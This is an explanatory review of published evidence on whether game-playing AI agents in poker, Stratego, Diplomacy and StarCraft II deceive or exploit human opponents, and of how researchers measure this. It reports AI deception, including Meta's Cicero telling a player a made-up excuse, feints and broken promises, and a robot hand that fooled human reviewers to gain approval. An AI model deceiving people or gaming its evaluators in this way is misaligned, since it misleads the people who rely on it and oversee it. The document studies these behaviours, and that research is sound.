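# Deception by AI agents in competitive video games against human players: the published evidence

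## What counts as deceiving or exploiting a human opponent

A game-playing AI agent is a computer program that observes the state of a game and chooses moves in order to win. Such programs beat the best human players at chess and Go, and later beat strong players at games in which people hide things from one another: poker, the real-time strategy game *StarCraft II*, and *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Misleading an opponent helps a player win these games, and researchers have reported agents that bluff, stage false attacks and break promises to people.

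Those reports raise the questions of whether agents trained to win learn to mislead people and whether they learn to exploit the habits and errors that human players share. The answers can differ, because an agent could mislead every opponent it meets without having learned anything about human beings.

### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and a training procedure makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. In a competitive game, the reward can be simply plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. The agent starts out moving almost at random and, over many games, comes to favor moves that tend to precede wins. The procedure never checks whether a move misled anybody. If walking a few soldiers past an enemy scout tends to precede wins, the agent will do it more often, without anyone having to program the trick.

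Training of this sort takes far more games than people could play, so developers commonly use self-play, in which the agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. When one version finds a good trick, later versions encounter it and learn to counter it.

In a game of imperfect information, players cannot see everything that matters, whereas chess players see the whole board. The hidden information might be an opponent's cards, or troops under the "fog of war", which in strategy video games covers any part of the map that a player's own units cannot see. Because these facts are hidden, a player can give an opponent a false impression of them.

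They also put predictable players at a disadvantage, as a toy example shows. An attacker strikes either the north or the south gate of a town, and a defender guards one of them. The attacker wins if the gate is unguarded. An attacker who picks between the gates at random, with equal odds, wins half the games on average whatever the defender does. A defender who picks the same way limits the attacker to winning half. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, which makes this pair of strategies an equilibrium. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. It gives no such guarantee with three or more players, because the others can gang up.

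Exploiting an opponent means departing from generally sound play to suit that opponent's errors, and gaining more against them as a result. Suppose an attacker wins by striking whichever of two gates is unguarded, and a human defender guards the north gate in seven games out of ten. An attacker who chooses between the gates at random, with equal chances, wins half the games, while one who always strikes south wins seven in ten. But if the defender notices and moves to the south gate, this strategy loses every game from then on.

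The example also shows why self-play matters for the second question. Two copies of an agent training against each other at the gates will push each other towards the even split, because each can exploit any lean by the other. This training doesn't show them that people lean north. An agent trained only by self-play has not faced a human during that training, so any fit between its play and a human bias (a regular, predictable departure from the choices that would serve the player best) needs separate proof. A lopsided score against people is not enough, because in games more complex than this one, people make many moves that lose to almost any sound play, and an agent can benefit from those errors without causing them. A fit could also arise by accident if the copies happened to share a weakness with people, but only games against people would reveal that.

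An agent can also pick up human habits from records of human games. Developers can train it to copy recorded moves before self-play begins, or use the records to build a model of how people choose. The agent may not learn to exploit those habits, because imitating a player and profiting from that player's mistakes are different skills.

### A definition without intention

Most discussion of these agents starts from the definition of deception in *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems misled people or other agents. The survey defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. "Systematically" excludes a single move that an opponent happens to misread. "As a means" excludes plain error, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong, because the false belief has to promote some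 outcome tied to how the system was trained or how it functions. An agent can deceive without words, for example with a column of troops, and without communicating anything false. In a text-based murder game, the survey counts a secret killer's sympathetic remarks about its victims as deceptive because they made players who had not witnessed the killing less likely to identify the killer.

The definition deliberately leaves out what the system believes or intends. When a person deceives, we usually explain it by saying that they wanted someone to believe something they knew was untrue. Park and colleagues think it is hard to say whether AI systems literally have beliefs and desires, and they want to address harm without first settling that question. In one of their examples, from outside games, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it when human reviewers,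 watching through a camera, approved. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it looked like a successful grasp. The reviewers' approval reinforced the trick, although the program had no explicit awareness that reviewers existed.

Park and colleagues suggest in an appendix that today's systems may well have beliefs and goals. They rely on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. But their definition of deception does not depend on this. They answer the objection that language models merely play roles by arguing that a system can learn to adopt a deceptive role, and that the people interacting with it will hold false beliefs either way.

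Other definitions of deception require intention. In *Deception*, a short entry on the AI Alignment Forum, plex, Ravid and Leventov define it as sharing information in a way that intentionally misleads. Under the formal definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), one agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the statement, and the deceiver does not believe the statement. The paper's example is a small war game in which one side chooses to defend or retreat and the other chooses whether to attack. The first side always defends, to signal strength. This definition is closer to Park and colleagues' than it looks, because belief and intention are defined only by how the agent behaves. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* develops a fuller theory of the same kind and notes that there had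 been no overarching account of deception for learning agents in games.

A later survey, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), tries to turn the behavioural approach into conditions that a researcher could check. It calls a signal deceptive if the receiver's resulting action benefits or could benefit the sender, if that action is reasonable given what the receiver now believes, and if the receiver's belief does not match the sender's. For example, an agent might feint by visibly marching troops north with no intention of attacking there. The human sees the troops and sensibly sends an army north, which benefits the agent. The third condition refers to the sender's belief, which is slightly awkward for a definition that claims to do without mental states. In a game, a researcher can usually substitute the facts that the agent has and the human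 lacks.

### The objection that a bluff is fair play

If producing false beliefs in order to win is deception, then every successful bluff in poker is deception, even though bluffing is part of playing poker well. Michael Rovatsos, a professor of artificial intelligence at Edinburgh, made this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving*, which collected comments on the survey *AI deception* (2024) when it appeared in the journal *Patterns*. He argued that bluffing in poker and backstabbing in *Diplomacy* are compatible with the rules, and that human players know they might be deceived and should expect the same of a machine. He also denied that the systems have any concept of deceiving.

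Daniel Chavez Heras of King's College London added that the surveyed agents were performing as they were supposed to, and that responsibility extends to whoever gave them their goals. Anthony Cohn of Leeds, by contrast, found it convincing that these systems deceive, if deception is defined only by its effects, and entirely unsurprising that they learned to do so.

Park and colleagues wrote their preprint before those comments and do not directly address the fair-play point, but some of their arguments could serve as a reply. They count behaviour as deceptive if people would call it deceptive in a human, and people do say that a poker player deceived the table. They argue that even an agent that plays only one game can still lead to harm, because the research behind it can contribute to later deceptive products. They add that competitive games select for deception, and that developers could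 choose cooperative games instead.

Park and colleagues have the stronger case for using the word "deception", because a player can be misled even when the rules allow it. A poker player knows that opponents will bluff but not whether a particular bet is a bluff. But the survey also recommends that regulators treat any AI system capable of deception as high-risk or worse by default. The objection is stronger here, because that rule would cover a poker program that plays exactly the game its opponents agreed to. The reply about later products is a prediction, and it needs evidence that skills learned in a game turn up outside it.

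The definition is also hard to apply to sound play. If the defending side in the war game is strong in six games out of ten and always defends, an attacker who has learned this habit will correctly put the chance of facing a strong defender at 60 per cent. If attacking is worthwhile only when the defender is more likely to be weak than strong, the attacker will not attack, which is a mistake in the four games out of ten when the defender is weak. Yet this attacker never held a false belief about the odds, and the defender only withheld information. But a newcomer who takes defence as proof of strength is deceived in those four games. Whether a well-balanced bluff deceives therefore depends partly on what the opponent knows about the bluffer, and a person meeting an agent for the first time usually knows very little.

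The rules of a game do not permit everything said during it. Park and colleagues report that Meta's *Diplomacy* agent, after ten minutes of server trouble, told a human player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Players may betray their allies in *Diplomacy*, but that permission does not obviously extend to a lie like this one.

### Three claims that a win can hide

Reports of an agent beating people often conflate three claims that need different evidence. An invented strategy game, in which players hold mines and defend a harbour, will help distinguish them.

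*The agent misleads its opponent.* It walks ten soldiers past the human's watchtower towards the northern mine. The human sends the army north to meet them, while the agent's main force lands at the harbour in the south. The human acts on a false belief, but the deception doesn't depend on a specifically human weakness, since any sensible player with the same view from the watchtower might do the same.

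An agent can win through speed alone, without deceiving its human opponent. For example, it might fight in four places at once and pull back each wounded soldier within a fraction of a second. The human sees and understands all four fights but cannot click fast enough to keep up. This speed advantage may decide the match.

*The agent has learned a specific human bias and exploits it.* Suppose people who lose a mine then guard it far more heavily than the danger warrants. An agent that has learned this raids the mine early, for little direct gain, and then attacks the harbour. It skips the raid against opponents who do not overreact, which suggests that the raid targets the bias. If the agent raided the mine against every opponent, the raid might simply be good general play that also works on people.

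One match can contain all three, and the final score does not distinguish between them. For instance, Park and colleagues write that feints helped DeepMind's *StarCraft II* agent defeat 99.8 per cent of active human players. That percentage measures strength, and an agent could reach it through quick, accurate play with almost no feints.

### Which games supply the evidence

A video game, in the ordinary sense, is a game that players control through a computer or console and watch on a screen, set in a world that exists only in software. *StarCraft II* and *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors sabotage a spaceship and lie to the crew, are both video games. Poker and *Diplomacy* began at the table and remain card and board games when people play them online. Park and colleagues give headings to five kinds of game in their survey of special-purpose systems, but label only *StarCraft II* a video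 game. The others are *Diplomacy*, poker, a bargaining game and the party game *Werewolf*.

Few controlled studies examine deception in video games proper, so much of the evidence has to come from related games such as poker and *Diplomacy*. Turn-based play largely removes the effect of hand speed, which is hard to separate from other factors in real-time games. Simplified forms of poker are small enough for researchers to calculate an equilibrium, which shows how much bluffing sound play requires. In *Diplomacy*, players write down promises before submitting their moves, so anyone can compare the two. But these settings differ from real-time video games. Poker players expect bluffs and can think about them without having to control dozens of units at the same time.

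## How deception and exploitation are measured in play

To show that an agent deceived a person by exploiting a human weakness, a researcher has to establish five things:

1. The agent gave a misleading signal.
2. The human formed a false belief because of it.
3. The belief changed what the human did.
4. The change helped the agent.
5. The agent's behaviour depends on the human tendency that made the trick work.

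An agent can deceive people without meeting the last condition. A claim that it has learned to exploit them needs all five.

### One feint, step by step

In the feint from the invented strategy game, ten soldiers march past the watchtower and draw the human's army north, away from the landing at the harbour.

*The misleading signal.* A recording of the match with the fog of war lifted shows that the agent's main force was already at sea when the column of ten soldiers passed the tower. This doesn't prove that the march was a feint, because the soldiers may have been a real second attack that the agent called off when the human's army arrived. To test this, the researcher can reload the saved position, keep the human's army at home and let the agent play on many times. The march was a genuine threat if the soldiers take the undefended mine every time, and it looks like a feint if they usually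 turn back.

The army's march north is weak evidence that the player held a false belief. A player might think the harbour is the more likely target and still guard the mine because losing it would be worse. To measure the belief, the researcher has to pause the game and ask the player how likely an attack is at each place, then ask the same question of players who never saw the column.

Researchers can measure how often a deception changes a player's action. Because the game is software, they can load the same position for 200 people and hide the column from half of them. Suppose 70 of the 100 who see the column send the army north, and 35 of the 100 who don't see it do the same. Seeing the column then changed the action of about 35 players in every 100.

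An agent that sends ten soldiers north as a feint has ten fewer for the landing. The feint helps only if drawing the defenders away is worth more than having those ten soldiers at the landing. To measure the benefit, the researcher needs to compare results from games in which the agent feints with results from games in which it has to keep the ten with the main force.

A feint may depend on a human tendency, such as overreacting to whatever one saw last. To test this, a researcher can pit the agent against a program that ignores the feinting column and check whether the agent marches it less often. An agent with fixed habits will march regardless, so the researcher can also train another agent in the same way, but without human opponents or records of human games. If that agent feints just as often, human habits probably don't explain the feint.

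### What each method can reach

Most claims about feints start with commentators and expert players. They are good at spotting possible feints because they know what a column of ten soldiers normally means. But they can usually see both sides' troops, and they often know which player is the machine. They also tend to call a move a trick after it has worked, since a feint that fools nobody looks like a waste of ten soldiers. Experts would give better evidence if they marked suspected feints in recordings with the players' names removed, before seeing how each battle ended.

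Win rates and ratings (a rating summarizes a player's results against other rated players in one number) do not measure any of the five on their own. But when a researcher compares two versions of an agent that differ in a single tactic, the difference in their results measures the benefit of that tactic.

Messages are better evidence of deception than troop movements, because a researcher can ask the sender whether a message was a lie. In a 2020 study of twelve *Diplomacy* games between people, Peskov and colleagues had senders mark whether each message was a lie and recipients mark whether they thought it was. The instructions defined a lie, roughly, as saying what you know to be false in order to deceive the listener. A message that the sender marked as a lie and the recipient accepted as true is close to a direct record of a false belief.

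Such records are scarce. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a study of how to detect deceptive offers, categorised the lies in this dataset and found that "deceptive moves", the kind most relevant to its purpose, made up less than 1.7 per cent of all messages. Other lies were more common. A sample of 1,000 messages that the researchers drew for evaluation contained 80 lies of all kinds.

The marks are also an imperfect measure of deception. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, point out that some top *Diplomacy* players deceive without saying anything untrue. They adopted the marking scheme for games between people and Cicero, Meta's *Diplomacy* agent, and let players mark anything they felt was deceptive, including hedging about an alliance. Recipients suspected 162 lies in messages from other people and were right about five. Their marks show whom they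 distrusted but are weak evidence of who was lying. An agent's own marks would be output from the program being tested, so researchers need some other record of what it was going to do.

One substitute is to record players' plans. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked each human player to enter intended moves before negotiation began. Cicero generates its messages from a set of planned moves, so the researchers could log these moves directly. They then compared plans, messages and final orders. They counted a player as persuaded if the player's orders included a move that someone else had suggested and that was not in the original plan. This method captures changes in what players did, and the log of Cicero's plans helps to show whether a message was misleading when Cicero sent it.

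A broken promise is harder to interpret, because plans change. In one of the paper's examples, Germany agrees to move to Sweden, then goes to Denmark to defend against France and doesn't tell England. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as deception because England may act on the agreement. A single case like this would not meet Park and colleagues' definition, because a false belief that arises by accident is not a means to an end. The method also requires an agent that produces a readable plan, and a network that goes straight from the visible map to its next click may not have one.

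The most direct way to find out whether players hold a false belief is to ask them what they believe during the game. Economists routinely do this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. A player may defect because they expect their partner to defect too, or because they expect cooperation and want to profit from it, and only their stated belief distinguishes the two cases.

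In a strategy game, asking a player "where do you expect the next attack?" may make them think of a feint. Researchers can limit this effect by asking only a random subset of players, and only once per game.

The best way to measure how much an agent benefits from deception is ablation, which means removing one part of a system to see how much the result depended on it. A feint is hard to remove from a trained network, but when the agent feints with a column of soldiers, the researcher can hide the column from the human player without moving it. If the agent then wins less often, it was benefiting from the human seeing the column, in addition to anything the soldiers did.

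Researchers can test whether a feint depends on a human tendency by also trying it against non-human opponents. If it gains a lot against people and nothing against a program that has never played a human, people have a weakness that the program lacks, though the agent may not have learned about that weakness.

### When people know they are playing a machine

All of these methods can give wrong results if the human players know whether their opponent is a machine or a person, because people treat the two differently even when both behave the same way. Keeping that information from the players is called blinding.

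Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, ran a laboratory experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma either with other people or with an artificial agent that acted on a human's behalf. People were equally likely to cooperate with either kind of partner in single-round games, but they cooperated less with the artificial agent in repeated games. The researchers also recorded players' expectations to identify those who defected while expecting their partner to cooperate. People were more likely to exploit an artificial agent in this way than to exploit a human.

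The difference could come from the label or from the way the agent plays. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, separated the two by varying the real partner and the stated partner independently. They recruited 698 people online for at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma:

| Real partner | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
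|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 | 180 |
| Bot | 160 | 188 |

The bot used a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes long runs of defection. People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with bots and 41 per cent with humans, averaged over what they had been told about their partner. But telling people that the bot was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which eliminated its advantage. The label had no clear effect in the first round, but a gap opened in the second and third, whatever the partner had done so far, and lasted throughout the game. Telling another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot as a human had essentially no effect.

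Labelling the bot as a bot also changed how it played. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of its expected payoff and becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation as that estimate falls. People defected more against bots they knew to be bots, so those bots' estimates fell further. This is a serious problem for studies of agents that adapt during play, because disclosure changes how people behave and researchers may mistake the agent's response to that change for its own strategy.

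The penalty varies by country and with the agent's behavior, so researchers cannot correct for it by subtracting a constant. Deroy (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, reports nine experiments in which people trusted AI partners but cooperated with them less than with humans. A later experiment that Deroy co-authored found this gap in the United States but not in Japan. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,152 people in which language-model agents had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as people draw from each other, and they sometimes broke promises made before the game, as the human players did. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, let 126 people chat with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 during repeated games and found high cooperation with it, but their human benchmark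 came from an earlier study by other researchers.

These experiments show that the label changes how people play, but they measure willingness to cooperate. A person who is more willing to exploit a machine could be either easier or harder for it to fool. It is therefore unclear whether the label would make a feint in a video game more or less likely to work, and the one study here that used such a game provides little evidence either way.

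*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) examines how *StarCraft II* players respond when they learn that their opponent has superhuman abilities. It compared three conditions: an opponent that appeared to play at human level, a superhuman agent whose abilities were not disclosed, and the same agent with its abilities disclosed. Players then rated the opponent from 1 to 5 for toxicity, fairness and trust. Most of the "players" were personas of novices and experts, which Google's Gemini model acted out from written descriptions. The researchers also ran the experiment with 32 real people.

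On fairness the two groups point in opposite directions. The expert personas gave the opponent 3.45 with disclosure and 1.55 without. The real players at every skill level thought the superhuman agent fairer when nobody had told them about it:

| Real players | Fairness, undisclosed | Fairness, disclosed | Trust, undisclosed | Trust, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3.50 | 2.20 | 3.50 | 4.80 |
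| Intermediate | 4.25 | 2.67 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| Expert | 3.75 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 4.60 |

With 32 people divided among three conditions and three skill levels, each average comes from only a few players, so even the consistent result on fairness is only suggestive. The persona results are weaker evidence still, because the paper attributes the expert personas' maximum toxicity score of 5.00 to the undisclosed superhuman agent in one place and to the human-level opponent in another, and Chua and colleagues call the persona statistics preliminary. They also describe experienced players who took disclosure as proof that the agent was unbeatable and settled for lesser goals, such as making the game last longer. If real players do this, a disclosed agent could win with hardly any deception, because its opponents have stopped trying to beat it.

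It is therefore worth hiding the agent's identity, as DeepMind did when it entered AlphaStar, its *StarCraft II* agent, in online ranked games. But players can still recognise an agent during play by its inhuman speed or odd phrasing. Researchers should ask players afterwards what they thought they were facing and when they decided, because a player who recognised the agent halfway through was blinded for only half the game. In *Diplomacy* games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues, players knew from the start that a bot was present and became good at identifying it. They marked their messages to the bot as lies at more than twice the rate of their messages to each other.

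An experiment that tells participants they are playing an AI agent shows how people fare when they knowingly play against the computer, as anyone who buys a game might. It is poor evidence of what the same agent would do to people who think it is human. Researchers can study both situations by separately varying who the opponent is and who participants are told it is, but this requires lying to half of them.

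### Why a few matches cannot isolate a tactic

Suppose the harbour feint raises the agent's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, which would be a lot for one trick. A standard approximation gives the number of games needed in each group, with and without the feint, as

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two chances of winning. The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 0.5 and 0.6 the answer is about 385 games in each group.

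An exhibition match against a professional might last ten games. Even if the agent wins all ten, its true win rate against that player could be as low as about 70 per cent. If it feinted in four of those games, it also won all six without the feint, so the results can't be used to estimate how much the feint contributed.

More games of the same kind would not show whether feints help the agent win, because the agent chooses when to feint. If it feints mainly when it is already ahead, feints will correlate with wins even if they achieve nothing. The games also aren't independent, since a professional who loses the harbour once will guard it next time. A researcher needs many players and has to choose randomly which games include the feint.

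A study needs far fewer players if it measures an effect closer to the trick. In the watchtower example, 70 per cent of players who saw the column sent the army north, against 35 per cent of those who didn't. By the same formula, detecting that difference takes about 28 players in each group. A small study can therefore show that a feint changes where players send their armies, even if it is far too small to show that the feint wins games.

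Even a fairly large number of games can reveal little about how messages affect final results. In an ablation of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of the agent play 180 games against each other, with three of the seven copies in each game able to send messages. Depending on the game, those three could use full natural language, send only messages about moves, or send random messages from old games. The best condition, messages about moves only, gained an estimated 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game) over random messages, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 supply centres.

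## Bluffs learned through self-play in poker and Stratego

Simple poker games avoid some of these measurement problems, because a little algebra shows how often a sound player should bluff. It also shows why a program that has never played a human learns to bluff. If a player bets only with strong hands, attentive opponents fold to every bet, and the strong hands win only the money already in the pot.

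### How much bluffing sound play requires

Suppose two players are contesting a pot of size P. The bettor holds a hand that is certain either to win or to lose, and the caller cannot tell which. The bettor can bet an amount B, or bet nothing and let the better hand take the pot. After a bet, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, and the two then compare hands.

The bettor should always bet a winning hand, because a bet can only add to the winnings. The harder decision is how often to bet a losing one. Let b be the share of all bets that are bluffs. A caller who calls gains P + B against a bluff and loses B against a winning hand, so calling breaks even when

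b(P + B) = (1 − b)B, which gives b = B/(P + 2B).

If bluffs are more common than this, the caller does best to call every bet. If they are rarer, the caller does best to fold every time. The same reasoning gives the caller's frequency, c. A bluff gains P when the caller folds and loses B when the caller calls, so bluffing breaks even when

(1 − c)P = cB, which gives c = P/(P + B).

With a pot of 1 and a bet of 1, bluffs make up one third of all bets and the caller calls half the time. With a bet of 2 into the same pot, bluffs rise to two fifths of bets and the caller calls one third of the time. In this game, the bettor should bluff more as the bets get larger, up to nearly half of all bets.

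Two copies of a program can arrive at these numbers with money as the only reward and no knowledge of human psychology. Suppose the bettor starts out never bluffing. The caller loses money on every call and learns to fold. A bluff then wins the pot every time, so the bettor learns to bluff, eventually so often that calling becomes profitable again. The frequencies can swing back and forth for a long time, but a suitable training method brings them to one third and one half.

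### A person who folds too often

Now let a human take the caller's seat and fold 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, with P and B still equal to 1. The bettor keeps to the equilibrium and doesn't react:

| Bettor's average gain | Caller folds 50% | Caller folds 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Per bet with a winning hand | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Per bluff | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Per bet overall | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's bluffs now succeed more often, but the human also calls its winning hands less often. The agent makes two bets with a winning hand for every bluff, so the loss of 0.1 on each of those bets cancels the gain of 0.2 on the bluff, and the agent earns exactly as much as before. Therefore, neither a successful bluff nor a high success rate shows that an agent exploited a human bias.

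A shift in bluffing frequency would be much better evidence. Each additional bluff against this person earns 0.2 units on average, so an agent that had learned about the folding would bluff more. Suppose half of the bettor's hands are winners. Over 100 hands, the equilibrium bettor bets all 50 winners and 25 of the losers and earns 75 units, whatever the caller does. Against a caller who folds 60 per cent of the time, a bettor who also bluffs with the other 25 losers earns 80. But if the caller notices and starts calling every bet, that bettor earns only 50.

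The extra five units are hard to collect safely. By the usual statistical standards, an agent needs about 190 bets against one player to tell whether that player folds 60 per cent of the time or 50 per cent. Real poker has far more situations than this one, and the agent would have to estimate the player's frequencies in each. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm describe both difficulties. They write that departing from equilibrium play exposes an agent to exploitation, and that existing methods for exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with human ability outside small games.

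An equilibrium strategy can still win a lot of money from people in larger games, where they make clear mistakes such as calling with a hand that cannot win.

### Pluribus and Libratus

Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus to play six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Each player gets two private cards, shared cards appear on the table, and there are four rounds of betting. They trained it in these steps:

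1. They shrank the game. The rules allow any whole-dollar bet from $100 to $10,000, but Pluribus considers between 1 and 14 sizes at each decision. During training it also treats similar hands, such as a ten-high and a nine-high straight, as identical.
2. The program began by playing at random against copies of itself, without any records of human play or of earlier programs.
3. In each iteration it simulated a hand and went back over one player's decisions. Because it knew every copy's strategy, it could work out how much each alternative action would have earned.
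4. It added the difference between what the alternative would have earned and what the player earned to a running total for that action, called the counterfactual regret. It then chose actions with higher totals more often.

If betting a weak hand would have earned more than folding it, the regret for not betting grows and the program bets such hands more often, which is how it learns to bluff. Training took eight days on a 64-core server, cost about $144 at cloud prices, and produced a rough strategy for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint.

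During play, Pluribus normally follows the blueprint only in the first betting round. After that, it searches for a finer strategy for its current situation. A chess program searches by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions it reaches, but this method fails when players hide information. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors. A program that looks one move ahead, and assumes that its opponent will pick each option a third of the time, gives rock, paper and scissors the same score of zero. It might then play rock every time and lose to anyone who switches to paper. Similarly, the value of a large bet on weak cards in poker depends on how often the program would make the same bet with strong ones. If the program chose the best action for its actual cards without considering the other cards it might have held, its bets would reveal its hand.

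In the main experiment, Pluribus played against five professionals at a time. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm did the work with Facebook, 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker played a total of 10,000 hands. The researchers divided $50,000 among the professionals based on their results. Each player kept one alias throughout, so the others could study that player's habits.

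Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25, after a statistical correction for some of the luck of the cards. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. Facebook AI equates this to about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar, which professionals consider a decisive margin. The result is less decisive statistically, since the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 1 thousandth of a big blind per hand to a gain of 97.

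In a second format, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The program beat them too, by 0.032 big blinds per hand, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the world's best six-player cash game player, later played the same number of hands.

Pluribus used a fixed strategy, so if one of the professionals folded too much, it could not have responded by bluffing that player more. Brown told Discover that Pluribus beat the professionals even when they had time to observe its strategy and adjust. An agent that relied on a trick people could see through would probably have done worse as the match went on.

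The published results give winnings but don't report bluffs separately or show how often players folded to them. The 10,000 hands were barely enough to establish that the program was ahead, so they would hardly have been enough to isolate the profit from its bluffs.

Libratus, an earlier program by Brown and Sandholm, is a simpler case because it played one opponent at a time. Fortune (2019) reports that it beat four professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reports that it won at a higher rate than Pluribus later did. Brown and Sandholm place it among the superhuman programs designed to approximate an equilibrium rather than to detect and exploit opponents' weaknesses. The result is again a total over all hands, so it measures Libratus's strength but not how many times it bluffed or how the professionals reacted to its bluffs.

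The guarantee that comes with equilibrium play against a single opponent does not extend to Pluribus. Its training method may not reach an equilibrium with six players, and even if it did, the other five might be playing a different one. The algebra for the one-bet game explains why a program like Pluribus bluffs, but nobody can use it to check whether Pluribus bluffed the right amount. Any claim of exploitation is therefore hard to assess, because nobody knows what sound play is in the six-player game and departures from it are hard to spot.

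### Hidden pieces in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players can see where the enemy pieces are but not what they are. When two pieces meet, both are revealed and the weaker one usually comes off the board. Players bluff through movement, for example by advancing a weak piece towards an enemy officer as though it were the strongest on the board. The opponent then has to decide whether to run or fight. Stratego bluffs therefore resemble troop feints in video games more closely than poker bluffs do.

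Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. A Texas hold'em player can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, while a Stratego player can choose among more than 10³³ starting arrangements of pieces. Nobody can calculate an equilibrium for a game of this size, so researchers have to approximate one through training.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, which DeepMind trained entirely by self-play. The main difficulty was that, as in the one-bet game, strategies swung back and forth as each side overcorrected for the other. To stop this, the researchers changed the reward so that a player is penalized for departing from a reference strategy and rewarded when the opponent departs from theirs. Learning then settles at a fixed point, which becomes the new reference, and the process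 repeats. In small games, they can prove that these repeated steps lead to an equilibrium. DeepNash does not search during play or explicitly model what the opponent's pieces might be.

DeepNash played 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022 and won 42 of them, which put it third in the site's rankings. Perolat and colleagues discuss its bluffing using positions from its games. These examples establish that DeepNash can bluff, but not how often it did so or whether people fell for its bluffs more than a copy of DeepNash would have.

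Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, are sceptical of the Gravon result because most strong players had already left the site, which listed only 25 people in its final ranking for 2022. The opponents also did not know that they were facing a bot, or that its strategy was fixed and they could safely use the same trick against it twice. This blinding is an advantage for studying deception, although it is a serious flaw for measuring strength. At a demonstration during the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

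Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, Ataraxos, which has a much stronger record against people. One network learns to arrange the pieces and another to move them, both by self-play from scratch. A penalty during training keeps their choices partly random. When the researchers relaxed the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast but then lost its variety, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. Training took a week on 16 graphics processors and used 163 million games.

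Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos also searches before each move:

1. A third network, trained on the program's own games, guesses what the opponent's hidden pieces are and produces many possible versions of the board.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays these versions forward, using its own move network for both sides.
3. It raises the probability of moves that turn out well, within limits, and then picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

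These steps use no knowledge of the human opponent. Ataraxos interprets a person's moves as if a copy of itself had made them, and it predicts the person's replies in the same way. When Sokota and colleagues removed the limit that keeps the search close to the move network, the program's rating fell from 2218 to 1733. The search then relied too heavily on this assumption and exploited quirks of the program's own network that other opponents did not share.

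Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in Stratego's history, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer earned $100 for each win on top of a $1,000 fee, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he had good reason to look for weaknesses and reuse any he found. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played 40 games against the program and won 2.

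Sokota and colleagues also trained a version for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side that calls for more risk-taking and bluffing. It won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. The closest was against Niemeijer, who lost 26 games to 21, with 3 draws, to a version without search. He then lost a second series to the full program 31 to 14, with 5 draws, despite having had 50 games to learn how it played.

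Players found that Ataraxos used some bluffs less often than people do and used others that people consider far too risky. The researchers report these impressions without counting the bluffs or analysing how opponents responded. They have published the moves of the 20 games against Niemeijer, so others could do both.

### Rebids in Liar's Poker

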